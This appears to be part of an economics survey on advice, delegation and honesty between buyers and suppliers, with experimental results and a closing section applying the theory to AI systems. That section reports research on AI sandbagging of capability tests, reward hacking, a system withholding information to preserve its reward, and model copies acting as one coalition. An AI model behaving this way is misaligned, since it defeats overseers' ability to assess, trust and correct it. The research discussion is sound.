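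Managers in another experiment were also reluctant to delegate. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (2012), Lai and Lim compared two games. In the first, advice should serve the manager much better than full delegation, and in the second she should delegate. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, behaviour largely matched these predictions, but many managers kept the decision in the second game. Lai and Lim attribute this to managers expecting workers to be less than fully strategic and so to reveal something useful. In the Amsterdam experiment, that expectation would have been roughly right at a 25% or 40% chance of conflict, but acting on it at 60% would have reduced managers' earnings.

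### Which questions an expert will answer honestly

A principal who keeps the decision has to choose what to ask about, since she rarely has time to discuss every part of a specification. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, studied an expert who agrees with the decision maker about the ideal action but disagrees about which errors matter most. This conflict differs from the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model.

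In the example, a firm's owner sets development budgets for two products. The manager knows both ideal budgets, but the owner has time to take in only one figure. The two ideal budgets are unrelated and equally variable, and the manager cares more about getting the total right than about the difference between the products.

Suppose the manager weights squared errors in the total three times as heavily as squared errors in the difference. If the owner asks about the first product and leaves the second at its average budget, the manager will distort the answer to bring the total closer to its ideal. When the second product needs 10 more than average, the manager adds 5 to the figure for the first. If the owner instead asks for the total and splits it evenly, the manager will answer honestly, because a false answer would move the total away from its ideal without changing the difference. The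 manager would also answer honestly about the difference.

Lipnowski and Ravid proved more generally that an expert can report honestly on a set of issues only if those issues are statistically unrelated to the ones left out and the expert's losses from the two sets are separate. The expert's priorities, not the decision maker's, therefore determine what the parties can discuss. If the expert sees the problem as the decision maker does, the best possible conversation becomes more valuable and the worst less valuable. For example, if the owner gives the first product a weight of 98 and the second a weight of 2, either honest figure is worth 50 to him. A manager who divides up the problem as the owner does could tell him the first product's budget, worth 98, but they might instead end up discussing the second, worth 2.

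Lipnowski and Ravid's model has no option to delegate, but delegation would solve the owner's problem completely. The owner and manager want the same pair of budgets, so the manager would choose exactly what the owner wants, whatever either thinks of the errors. The result is therefore most useful where the decision maker cannot delegate, like the school board in another of their examples, which hears from the head of a teachers' union. It is also less useful when a supplier paid a fixed price wants a smaller system than the buyer does, because the two disagree about which system is ideal.

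### When the agent has to find out first

In all these models, the agent already knows the state. A consultant often has to investigate it, and then the principal also has to worry about how hard the consultant will look. Ilinov and colleagues considered an agent who wants the right action as much as the principal does but bears the whole cost of learning which action is right. The principal in their model can choose among agents who start with different opinions.

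The principal does best to hire an agent who leans the same way as she does but is less certain. With two possible actions, the agent's initial odds should be the square root of hers. If she is 90% sure that action R is right, her odds are 9 to 1, so she should look for an agent with odds of 3 to 1, who is 75% sure.

Their formulas show how much the principal gains from this. If the cost of learning is just high enough that an agent who is 90% sure of R doesn't investigate, that agent always chooses R and, by the principal's estimate, is right 90% of the time. An agent with no initial opinion investigates and is right 90% of the time in either state, which is no better for her. An agent who is 75% sure of R chooses correctly 97.5% of the time when R is right and 67.5% of the time when L is, so she expects that agent to be right 94.5% of the time.

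This agent does equally well as an adviser. If it recommends L, the principal, who sees only the recommendation, now thinks L is right with probability 75%, so she follows the advice. The agent expects this and investigates as thoroughly as if it had the final say. Ilinov and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists for any number of actions when each is either right or wrong. They also found that the principal gains nothing by restricting the agent's choices, whereas in some other models banning a safe option makes the agent work harder.

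Delegation still has the advantage of a single equilibrium, while advice also allows a babbling equilibrium in which the agent does not investigate. The equivalence also fails when actions can be more or less right, as with the size of a system. A principal who disagrees even slightly with the agent would then adjust every recommendation a little, and the agent would no longer report as if its choice were final.

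## Promises, honesty and free conversation in contracting experiments

In the models so far, a supplier tells the truth only when it expects to earn more by doing so. But many people dislike lying itself, so their statements can be more informative than the models predict. This could help a buyer most where the supplier's interests conflict with hers. The senders in Cai and Wang's experiment were more honest than their payoffs gave them reason to be, but the suppliers in Onderstal and Yang's experiment showed hardly any such honesty, so a buyer cannot always count on it.

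### Why people keep their word

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) reviewed 72 experiments in which people privately learned something and were then paid in proportion to what they reported. According to *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap* (Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, 2021), the results fit best if people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to look honest probably does less to prevent bad advice than broken promises, because a supplier that recommended the wrong system can usually claim it made a mistake.

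There are two main explanations of why people keep promises that nobody can enforce. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) argued that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and the person who made it feels guilty about disappointing them. Vanberg (2008) argued instead that people want their actions to match their words. The two accounts differ when the listener never believed the promise, because breaking it would cause little guilt but would still be inconsistent with what the person said.

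Talk can also help people who have no moral feelings about what they say. Two parties who would both gain from the same plan may fail to carry it out because neither knows what the other expects. A short conversation can settle this, and afterwards neither has a reason to deviate from the plan.

### Free promises and paid promises

Kirchsteiger and colleagues designed a game in which a promise should be informative if it is costly but not if it is free. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Half of all players are *conditional cooperators*, who earn most if both cooperate, and half are *defectors*, who always earn more by not cooperating. Players know only their own type.

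| Player's type and choice | Earns if the partner cooperates | Earns if the partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| Conditional cooperator, does not | 24 | 20 |
| Defector, cooperates | 22 | 10 |
| Defector, does not | 24 | 20 |

Before choosing, players could promise to cooperate or stay silent. A defector who persuades a cooperator to cooperate earns 24 instead of 20. Since only half of all partners are cooperators, a false promise is worth at most 2 on average. A fee of 3 for each promise should therefore deter defectors, while cooperators could pay it, recognise each other and earn

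(50 + 20) / 2 − 3 = 32

If promises are free, defectors should make them as often as cooperators do. The promises then reveal nothing, and cooperators can earn at most 30 in equilibrium, the same as without any messages.

The experiment had 200 participants in Düsseldorf, who played 15 rounds and changed partners after each one. Fifty-six participants could not send messages, 72 could make promises for free and 72 had to pay to make them.

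| | No messages | Free promises | Promises at a fee of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' highest equilibrium earnings | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Cooperators' actual earnings | 21.7 | 30.81 | 26.77 |
| Cooperators who promised | – | 82% | 49% |
| Defectors who promised | – | 43% | 4% |

Free promises worked better than paid ones, and cooperators who could make free promises earned slightly more than the theoretical maximum. Defectors declined more than half the time to make a false promise, even though it was free and, given how others behaved, would have raised their earnings. These rates imply that a player who promised was a cooperator about 66% of the time, and a player who stayed silent only 24% of the time.

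The fee stopped nearly all defectors from making promises, but it also stopped half of the cooperators. When two cooperators met, both cooperated in 81% of cases when promises were free and in 63% when they carried a fee. So a fee that makes promises more credible can leave people worse off if it stops too many honest people from making them.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues explain the results with a model in which half the players always keep their promises. A promise-keeper who plans to defect stays silent, because a promise would commit them to cooperating. The model has an equilibrium in which cooperators earn 31.25 with free promises and another in which they earn 27 with paid ones, both close to what cooperators actually earned. But the researchers set the share of promise-keepers at one half after seeing how many defectors had stayed silent, so the close fit for free promises is weaker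 evidence than it looks.

### Statements before and after the work

*Timing of Communication* (2019), by Bhattacharya, Nielsen and Sengupta, tests whether people are more honest when they promise what they will do or when they report what they have done. The paper calls the promises "ex ante", but they come before the effort, not before a contract, and cannot affect a price.

The experiment had 284 participants at Ohio State University, 211 workers and 73 managers. Workers spent four minutes converting letters into numbers and could switch freely between a personal project, which paid them directly, and a joint project, which could benefit the manager. A joint project with *n* letters succeeded with probability *n*/(*n* + 23). The manager, who could not see the work, then decided whether to invest. She earned 130 points if she invested and the project succeeded, 10 if she invested and it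 failed, and 70 if she did not invest. The worker received 120 points whenever she invested.

A purely selfish worker would therefore put no effort into the joint project, and the manager would never invest. One group of workers told the manager before starting how many letters they would convert for the joint project, and the other group told her afterwards how many they had converted. In both groups, the manager decided whether to invest after the work was done. The table covers the 190 workers who recommended that she invest.

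| Average number of letters | Statement before the work | Statement after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by the worker | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Converted for the joint project | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| Exaggeration | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| Manager's discount from the claim | 22.0 | 9.9 |

Workers exaggerated far more when they spoke before doing the work. Overconfidence explains little of this, because everyone had practised the task and forecast their own performance. Even if all the letters by which workers missed their forecasts would have gone to the joint project, those who spoke before the work would still have exaggerated by 29.5 letters on average. They were also more likely to claim a number they thought impossible (17% against 6%).

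The effect on effort is less certain. The difference of about seven letters is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), though it comes close after controlling for ability and background (*p* = 0.055). The pattern over time is clearer. About half of the workers in each group began with the joint project, but that share then fell among those who had already made their statement and rose among those who still had to make one. In the last two minutes, workers who had already made their statement converted 14.8 letters for the joint project, while the others converted 22.4.

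Guilt about the manager's expectations does not seem to explain the whole difference in honesty. Workers who spoke first expected the manager to discount their claims more heavily, but most of the difference remained after Bhattacharya and colleagues controlled for this. Many people may find it worse to lie about something they have done than to make a promise they won't keep.

Managers gained almost nothing from the more honest reports. They invested about 55% of the time in both groups and could expect to earn $7.07 when workers spoke first and $7.24 when workers spoke afterwards. They would have earned $7.00 by never investing. Managers knew that workers exaggerated, but not by how much.

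A supplier's advice on a specification is a claim about the buyer's situation rather than a promise or a report of the supplier's own work. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013) in which people were much more willing to lie about such outside facts than about their own actions, even when both lies had the same consequences for the listener. This may help explain why Onderstal and Yang's suppliers lied so freely. It also suggests that a buyer might learn more by asking a supplier what it installed for similar customers than by asking what she needs.

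### Flexible contracts and the room for disappointment

Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree on a price before either knows what the work will cost. A *rigid* contract makes that price final, while a *flexible* contract lets the buyer pay more once the cost is known, though she is free to pay nothing extra. Hart and Moore (2008) argued that this flexibility can cause trouble because people judge an outcome by what the contract led them to expect. A supplier that had hoped for a generous extra payment and gets a small one may retaliate by cutting quality, which economists call *shading*.

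In *Let's Talk*, Brandts, Charness and Ellman (2016) asked whether conversation removes this problem. According to the 2012 working version, 176 people took part in Valencia, half with a chat window and half without. Each buyer met a different supplier in each of ten rounds, offered a rigid or a flexible contract and named a starting price. If the supplier accepted, a random draw set its cost at 0 or 20, and both parties saw the result. Under a flexible contract, the buyer could then make a further payment.

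Finally, the supplier chose the quality. Inferior quality was worth 10 to the buyer, normal quality 30 and superior quality 45. Normal quality cost the supplier nothing extra, while inferior or superior quality cost it 1. A supplier could therefore help or harm the buyer a lot for very little money. When they had the chat window, the buyer and supplier could write to each other from the moment they met until the supplier chose the quality.

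| Treatment and contract | Share of offers | Offers rejected | Inferior quality | Superior quality | Buyer's earnings | Supplier's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, rigid | 55.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% | 3.7% | 10.80 | 7.81 |
| No chat, flexible | 44.6% | 33.2% | 40.5% | 3.0% | 8.84 | 7.96 |
| Chat, rigid | 25.3% | 18.0% | 14.3% | 49.4% | 12.66 | 16.68 |
| Chat, flexible | 74.7% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 74.3% | 17.02 | 20.95 |

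Without chat, rigid contracts did slightly better for the buyer and were somewhat more popular, although buyers preferred them in only two of the four sessions. Chat reversed this. Flexible contracts became three times as common as rigid ones and earned the two parties about 38 combined, compared with 29 for rigid contracts. Their share of offers also grew with experience, from 60% in the first two rounds to 80% in the last two.

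Without chat, buyers with flexible contracts paid only 1.77 more when the cost was 20 than when it was 0, so suppliers bore nearly all of the risk. With chat, the difference was 5.83. In 87% of the conversations that led to a flexible contract, the parties clarified what the extra payment would be. Pairs that did so earned 39.07 together, compared with 33.84 for pairs that did not. The difference was larger for friendliness (43.08 against 36.03). These comparisons do not show what caused the higher earnings, because pairs that got on well may also have talked more openly.

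Suppliers made 185 promises about quality in chats that led to a contract. They delivered superior quality in 79% of these cases and inferior quality in only 5%. Keeping such a promise took little sacrifice, since superior quality cost the supplier 1 and gave the buyer 15 more than normal quality did.

### When suppliers use the conversation to ask for more

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2023), in *When Talking Doesn't Help*, found much less benefit in a market where suppliers compete. They recruited 768 students in Zurich, put them in groups of two buyers and two suppliers, and changed the groups every round. Each supplier could serve both buyers, so capacity was twice demand.

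A buyer first chose a rigid or a flexible contract, and suppliers then competed for it in an auction. The price started at 35 and rose until a supplier accepted. This became the final price in a rigid contract and the minimum price in a flexible one, where the buyer could choose any price from that minimum up to 95 after learning the supplier's cost. The cost was 20 with a probability of 80% and otherwise 80. The price in a rigid contract was always too low to cover the high cost, so when the cost was high, no trade took place and each side received 10. The product was worth 140 to the buyer, but the supplier could spend 5 to reduce this to 100.

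In half of the sessions, buyers and suppliers could contact each other in a chat that worked like a telephone, so either could refuse a call. The table shows the results when buyers always learned the supplier's cost.

| | Rigid, no chat | Rigid, chat available | Flexible, no chat | Flexible, chat available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price when the cost is low | 44.5 | 41.0 | 48.3 | 61.3 |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.5 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 67.1 |
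| Supplier's average profit | 21.6 | 18.7 | 24.3 | 36.1 |

Chat raised the price under flexible contracts by 13 when the cost was low, but at a given price, suppliers with chat were more likely to cut quality than suppliers without it. Total profits did not change significantly. Chat mainly moved money from buyers to suppliers.

Three coders read the messages and found that suppliers spent much of the conversation lobbying. In chats before the contract, 67% of suppliers asked for a flexible contract and 62% for a high price. When a flexible contract followed, 91% of suppliers asked for a high price at some point and 76% promised normal quality in return. Only 9% made threats. Fehr and colleagues suggest that a supplier who has asked for more and been refused feels worse about a low price than one who never had the chance to ask. Buyers could have prevented some disappointment by announcing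 a low price in advance, but only 2% did so before choosing a contract.

Cutting quality costs the buyer 40, so a self-interested buyer would pay at most 40 above the minimum to prevent it. With chat, 15% of buyers with flexible contracts and a low-cost supplier paid more than that, compared with 1% without chat. Nearly all of them paid 80, which splits the gains equally.

Among buyers who could chat, those who chose a rigid contract and did not talk earned the most, averaging 86.5. Those who chose a rigid contract and talked averaged 77.7, and those who chose a flexible contract and talked averaged 66.8. Fehr and colleagues caution that buyers chose whether to talk, so differences between the buyers may explain part of the gaps in earnings.

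In a further pair of treatments, the buyer learned the supplier's cost only 20% of the time. Otherwise the supplier could send a standard message claiming a high or a low cost. This is closer to the case of a buyer who needs advice, because the supplier knows something she does not and gains if she believes the wrong thing. Free conversation made the claims barely more credible. When a supplier claimed a high cost, the claim was true 24% of the time without chat and 32% with it, a difference that was only marginally significant. A buyer who heard no message would have put the probability of a high cost at 20%. Only 51% of possible pairs opened a chat, compared with 77% when the buyer always knew the cost.

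### Why talk helped in Valencia and not in Zurich

Conversation had much more room to raise earnings in Valencia than in Zurich. In Valencia, a buyer and supplier could earn 44 together on average, including what they started with, if the supplier always delivered superior quality. Without chat, they earned between 17 and 19. In Zurich, a pair with a flexible contract and normal quality would average 108, and pairs without chat already earned 98 across both types of contract, so even a perfect conversation could have added only about a tenth.

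A supplier's promise was also worth more in Valencia, where the supplier could offer something the buyer rarely got otherwise. In Zurich, the best a supplier could promise was not to damage its own product. Even without chat, suppliers with low costs left the product undamaged 90% of the time under rigid contracts and 78% under flexible ones. Buyers who paid a much higher price for that promise were therefore mostly paying for something they would have received anyway.

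Competition matters too. In Valencia, one buyer faced one supplier, who could turn down a poor offer. The two could agree on how to share the cost in each case, and a supplier who had accepted the plan had little reason to feel cheated later. In Zurich, the auction let the buyer keep most of the gains, and suppliers used the chat to argue about their share. Still, competition alone may not explain why buyers gained so little from talking. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers (2015), also with competing suppliers, buyers could announce their planned prices in numbers before the auction, and this reduced shading somewhat. Buyers in Zurich could have made similar announcements in the chat but almost never did.

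The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most. An experiment that added a superior quality to the Zurich market and kept the competition would help to separate the explanations.

In both experiments, suppliers gained more from conversation than buyers did. In Valencia, suppliers' earnings rose by 167% and buyers' by 54%. Buyers there gained despite paying higher prices because quality improved so much. In Zurich, the supplier's average profit across both contracts rose from 23.6 to 31.8, while the buyer's fell from about 75 to 70.

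### Talk before the buyer chooses a supplier

Buyers often exchange messages with several suppliers before choosing one. *Bilateral communication in procurement auctions* (Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Sterner, 2024) studies such messages when the buyer cannot check quality in time. In the experiment, 72 students in Essen played 18 rounds, with one buyer and two suppliers in each auction. The buyer wrote a message to both suppliers. Each supplier replied with a price and a message, and secretly chose a quality between 50% and 100%. The buyer then picked a supplier using the prices and messages. Nobody learned the outcome of any round until the experiment ended.

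A full-quality project was worth 500 cents to the buyer and cost the supplier between 100 and 500, and both amounts fell in proportion to quality. A supplier with a full cost of 200 could save 100 by delivering the minimum quality of 50%, but the buyer would lose 250. Average quality was about 70%, although selfish suppliers would always deliver the minimum. Buyers did not clearly benefit, because prices were higher too. Their average profit of 48 cents a round was not significantly different from what they would have earned if every supplier had delivered the minimum and bid accordingly. Suppliers earned significantly more than they would have in that case.

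Suppliers made specific promises in 42% of their messages. Those who promised the buyer a profit above 126 cents made offers worth about 35 cents more to her than comparable offers without a promise. The promises were still far too optimistic, since the average offer was worth only 21 cents. Offers with modest promises were worth no more than offers without a promise, and when the buyer had made only a modest request, they were worth 62 cents less, though this figure is based on just 50 offers.

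Buyers who asked for a specific profit or quality earned about 20 cents more per round than buyers who didn't, but they asked in only 54 of 432 rounds. The difference was about the same size for high and low requests but was statistically significant only for high ones. Since every buyer could send messages, the experiment cannot show what buyers would have earned without them. Buyers who made specific requests may also have been better at choosing suppliers.

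Brosig-Koch and colleagues also describe evidence from real markets. In an earlier study, Brosig-Koch and Heinrich (2018) found that buyers in the laboratory preferred suppliers who made specific promises. In the field, where suppliers could not make such promises, buyers preferred messages that reduced social distance. Strunk and colleagues (2022) and Ludwig and colleagues (2022) found that on procurement platforms, how a supplier's message affects its chance of winning depends on what the buyer has asked for. These findings concern which messages win contracts, not whether the messages are true.

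A related experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues compared binding and non-binding quality requests to suppliers. Contrary to standard theory, suppliers delivered higher quality when buyers made higher non-binding requests. But buyers would have earned more if they had chosen binding requests more often. When a contract could specify quality, a binding clause was the safer choice, even with partly honest suppliers.

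Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem of lobbying. In *Auctions vs. Negotiations*, Fugger, Gillen and colleagues (2025) compared negotiations, in which the buyer and suppliers could talk, with auctions, in which they could not communicate directly. In their experiments with students and procurement professionals, communication raised the price. Within the negotiations, they found that low opening offers and references to competing suppliers helped bring prices down. They recommend auctions with limited communication for buyers who want a low price, particularly when many suppliers compete.

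This agrees with the higher prices in Zurich but does not refute Bajari and colleagues' argument that auctions can stifle useful advice on complex projects. Comparing prices does not measure what a conversation might add to the specification, and in an aligned setting a buyer can still ask the winner for advice after the auction has fixed the price.

### Which effects depend on human motives

Some of these effects would remain if people cared only about money. A fee of 3 would still discourage false promises worth at most 2. Two conditional cooperators who knew each other's type would still benefit from agreeing to cooperate, because each would then earn more by keeping to the agreement. Truthful advice after an auction in the aligned setting also doesn't depend on a preference for honesty.

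Free promises in Düsseldorf were informative only because many defectors disliked making promises they would break. Some such motive must also explain why workers who reported after the task were more honest, because a selfish worker would exaggerate whenever it might help. In Essen, a selfish supplier would have ignored the buyer's request and delivered the minimum quality.

The effect of chat in Valencia also depended on human motives. Two selfish parties would trade at normal quality and earn a combined 30, with or without chat. Real pairs earned only 17 to 19 without chat, because suppliers rejected many offers and often spent money to deliver inferior quality. With chat and a flexible contract, they earned 38. The same suppliers were willing to hurt a buyer they thought unfair and to do more than the contract required for one who had treated them well.

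Rigid contracts owe their appeal to resentment. If suppliers in Zurich never retaliated and competition held the price at 35, a buyer would earn 105 when the cost was low. When the cost was high, she would earn 45 under a flexible contract and 10 under a rigid one. Her expected profits would be

Flexible: 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 45 = 93

Rigid: 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 10 = 86

A buyer who fixes the price to avoid a quarrel gives up 7 points on average. She needs this protection only if her supplier can take offence. Otherwise, she would always prefer the flexible contract.

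## Which assumptions hold when the supplier is an AI system

People now ask AI systems what to build, and often have the same system build it. A clinic that needs booking software can describe its work to a language model, ask for a design and then have the model write the code. The clinic is the principal, and the AI system takes the supplier's place. The earlier results carry over if five premises hold:

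1. The system knows something about the best specification that the user does not.
2. Its behaviour looks like the pursuit of something partly different from what she wants.
3. What it gains from a specification changes once it has the task.
4. Nobody can verify its advice on arrival, and false advice costs it no more than true advice.
5. The user cannot commit in advance to how she will use the advice.

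Crawford and Sobel's model needs all of these except the third. Onderstal and Yang's rule about when to ask needs the third as well.

Some work in law and computer science supports applying principal-agent theory to AI systems. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, regards the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the challenges AI agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a similar case based on hidden information and misaligned goals. Those two features are enough to make an AI system's advice suspect, but a user cannot determine from them alone when to ask for it.

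### The dispute over agency theory

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, at the expense of what people care about, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a claim that agency problems become catastrophic as agents get smarter. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he replied that he knew of no support for this in the large literature on agency, where models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers to choose from, and he put the burden of argument on those who think AI is different.

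Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, argued that we cannot count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched the literature and consulted contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that conclusions depend heavily on the details of each model and that most models assume enforceable contracts. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually high rents, and that the main harm would come later, from what AI systems did with the influence they had gained.

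Hanson reasonably objected in the comments that one can call any theory's assumptions unproven, but the sensitivity that Carlier and Davidson describe matters for advice on specifications. In Onderstal and Yang's model, suppliers lose their reason to mislead the buyer before the award if a specification adds the same amount to every supplier's cost instead of multiplying that cost.

Hanson is also right that a clever agent need not be a bad adviser. Onderstal and Yang's suppliers reason perfectly and know the best location, and in the aligned setting the buyer gets it by asking them after awarding the contract. But their buyer also reasons perfectly, and she knows which setting she is in because she knows every possible location and how the suppliers' costs vary by location. A clinic manager who asks a language model about database design may not know the possible designs or how the supplier's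 costs vary between them.

### What the system knows

The first premise is the easiest to accept for technical questions, but the user has private knowledge too. The clinic knows how often patients miss appointments and which of its rooms have no internet connection. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives both the user and the AI systems private observations and lets them talk over several rounds. Unlike Onderstal and Yang's suppliers, an AI system often has to question the user before it has anything to reveal.

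Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that an AI system can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. The system's claim that it can't build the elaborate version may therefore be false, but a working prototype proves that it can. Its claims about whether the clinic needs that version are still cheap talk.

Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry to study *sandbagging*, in which a system deliberately underperforms on a test. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, she can give more freedom to systems that pass, because the weaker, more biased ones cannot pass. In the simplest version of the model, she does as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, she would like to restrict them more, but they can avoid this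 by deliberately failing the test. Her best option is then to offer every system the same permissions, and she learns nothing useful from the test.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A developer who trains a system by *reinforcement learning* writes a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this function to an incomplete contract. Like parties to a contract, developers cannot foresee every case, leave some out to save effort, and cannot reward what they cannot measure. They may also leave gaps because they plan to revise the reward when they know more. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling around the targets instead of finishing the race.

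Law, reputation and conscience help fill the gaps in human contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room in which a vase later appears. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must give AI systems access to such outside norms. They don't think a fixed list of values would be enough, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment.

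Comparing a reward function to a contract makes a partial conflict of interest plausible. A developer may reward code that passes tests, while the clinic also needs code that its staff can maintain. But a contract gives someone with existing interests a reason to act, whereas a reward function helps to form the behaviour in the first place. A worker handles situations the contract doesn't cover according to their own interests and norms, but an AI system's behaviour in situations the reward doesn't cover depends on how training generalises, which the developer may not be able to predict.

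### Bias without strategy

Bergemann and colleagues say that an AI system's "preferences" can be understood as whatever training has reinforced, as a compact description of consistent choices, or as a benchmark that competent systems will approach as they compete in markets. None of these interpretations requires the system to have feelings or conscious wishes.

Cheap-talk theory assumes not only that the adviser chooses consistently but also that its messages respond to how the listener uses them. Suppose a system always recommends a size 0.05 above the best one, whatever the user does. A user who knows this can subtract 0.05 and learn the exact answer. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeatedly rank AI options first when people ask for recommendations. A user who knows about a fixed tendency like this can discount it. Crawford and Sobel's vague intervals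 apply only when the adviser adapts to the discount.

Training on results could produce that adaptation. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model with a simple learning algorithm. The algorithm estimates the payoff from each message in each state. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state, but sometimes experiments. The receiver knows which messages the algorithm currently sends in each state and responds as well as possible.

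Calvano and colleagues prove that no pattern of messages is stable when the sender is biased. In their simulations, the algorithm sends the same message for all states above a threshold and reveals lower states almost exactly. It keeps inflating its reports of the lower states, so the meaning of each message keeps changing. Both sides still do better than in Crawford and Sobel's most informative equilibrium, partly because the algorithm adjusts its messages state by state and ignores how changing the message in one state affects the receiver's response in others.

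This suggests the standard model can be too pessimistic about trained advisers. But the result assumes the receiver always knows what the messages currently mean, and a clinic manager who asks for a design once every few years cannot keep track of how those meanings change.

### What takes the place of price and rent

Awarding a procurement contract changes the supplier's incentives because it fixes the price. An AI system usually receives no wage. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could serve as the wage in a model, but *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it. Paying more to the company that runs an AI system does not by itself change the system's answers, so the company's incentives and the system's need to be analyzed separately.

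| In procurement | For the company that sells the AI service | For the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Subscription or terms of use | Reward function and instructions |
| Price | Flat fee or charge per token | Reward for the result |
| Cost of a specification | Computing used | Lower chance of a high score |
| Rent | Revenue above cost | Extra reward from one specification over another |
| Award | Customer signs up | User assigns the task |

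Many companies charge per *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the company, not the model, as the agent. The company can overstate the number of tokens because the same word, such as "Damascus", can consist of two tokens or four, and the customer cannot see which the model produced. The paper shows that charging by the character removes the incentive to overstate. It also notes that the seller sets the price in this market, whereas in standard contract theory the principal designs the contract.

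A seller that charges by the character would still have an incentive to recommend a larger project. Suppose a simple design costs the seller 60 in computing and an elaborate one costs 100. If the seller charges one and a half times its cost, its profit is 30 on the simple design and 50 on the elaborate one, so it has the same reason to recommend the elaborate one before and after the customer signs up. This resembles the cost-plus contract discussed earlier, under which late advice is no more trustworthy than early advice.

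A flat fee can bring the reversal back. Suppose the seller offers a basic plan at 70, enough for the simple design, and a full plan at 120. Before the sale, the seller stands to earn 10 if the customer thinks she needs the simple design and 20 if she thinks she needs the elaborate one. Once she has paid 120, it earns 60 if it delivers the simple design and 20 if it delivers the elaborate one.

These incentives affect the advice only if the seller builds them into the system, for example through training or hidden instructions. Instructions may be a weak way to do this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user stops sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A system can also have a bias that costs its seller money, such as a habit of recommending elaborate designs to customers on a flat fee. Changing the price would not remove that habit unless the seller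 then retrained the model.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) proposes paying for quality instead of tokens. The supplier secretly chooses a model and how many tokens to use, and quality rises towards a ceiling as it uses more. The user pays a share of the result's value. If *τ* is the smallest share at which a given model is worth running, and the supplier keeps to that model, the best share for the user is √*τ*. With *τ* = 0.04, she pays 20% and gets 80% of the highest possible quality.

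This works when the user can measure quality, as with the mathematics problems that Sreenivas and Larson used to calibrate their model. It does not help a user who cannot tell whether she ordered the right thing. Another difficulty is that a well-known argument for paying agents a fixed share assumes that they cannot severely harm the principal, for example through sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute notes this in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the agenda of its research fund, the Alignment Project.

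**The system.** Training could also create a reversal. Suppose the system passes the final tests 95% of the time with a simple design and 70% of the time with an elaborate one, while a rival model passes 94% and 40% of the time. The user gives the work to whichever model is clearly better at the chosen design and picks at random if they are about equal. If training rewards a system only when it gets the job and passes the tests, its expected rewards are:

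| Design | Before the user chooses a model | After the system has the task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Elaborate | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Before the user chooses a supplier, the system gains from the design on which it most outperforms its rival, and afterwards from the one it is most likely to complete. The rival does better with the simple design at both times, so the user would hear from two advisers biased in opposite directions. That may help her more than advisers who are all biased the same way, as Onderstal and Yang's suppliers are.

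The example requires training that covers both the competition for the task and the task itself. If developers score each plan on whether a rater likes it and each program on whether it passes tests, the early advice will tend to please the rater and need not depend on the gap between models. The third premise is therefore the least secure of the five. When a user consults the same system before and after assigning it the task, its incentives may not have changed.

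A different consequence of honesty may matter more for future systems. UK AISI points out that developers can change an AI sender's objective in response to what it has done. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how a system that predicts such a change might withhold information to preserve its current reward. An honest answer could then lead developers to change the system's objective, much as an honest answer before an auction can reduce a supplier's margin.

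### Copies as a coalition

Asking one model three times does not provide three independent suppliers. The group neologism-proofness test, which rules out honest early advice in the aligned setting, assumes that suppliers can deviate together. That seemed unlikely for rival firms that cannot talk to each other, but it seems more plausible for copies of the same model.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they can act alike without communicating. If a question leads one copy to make no recommendation, it will probably lead the others to do the same. If the copies also face the same incentives, the user in effect has one adviser, and a majority vote does not protect her. In the misaligned setting, the similarity helps because when copies arrive at honest advice, they do so together.

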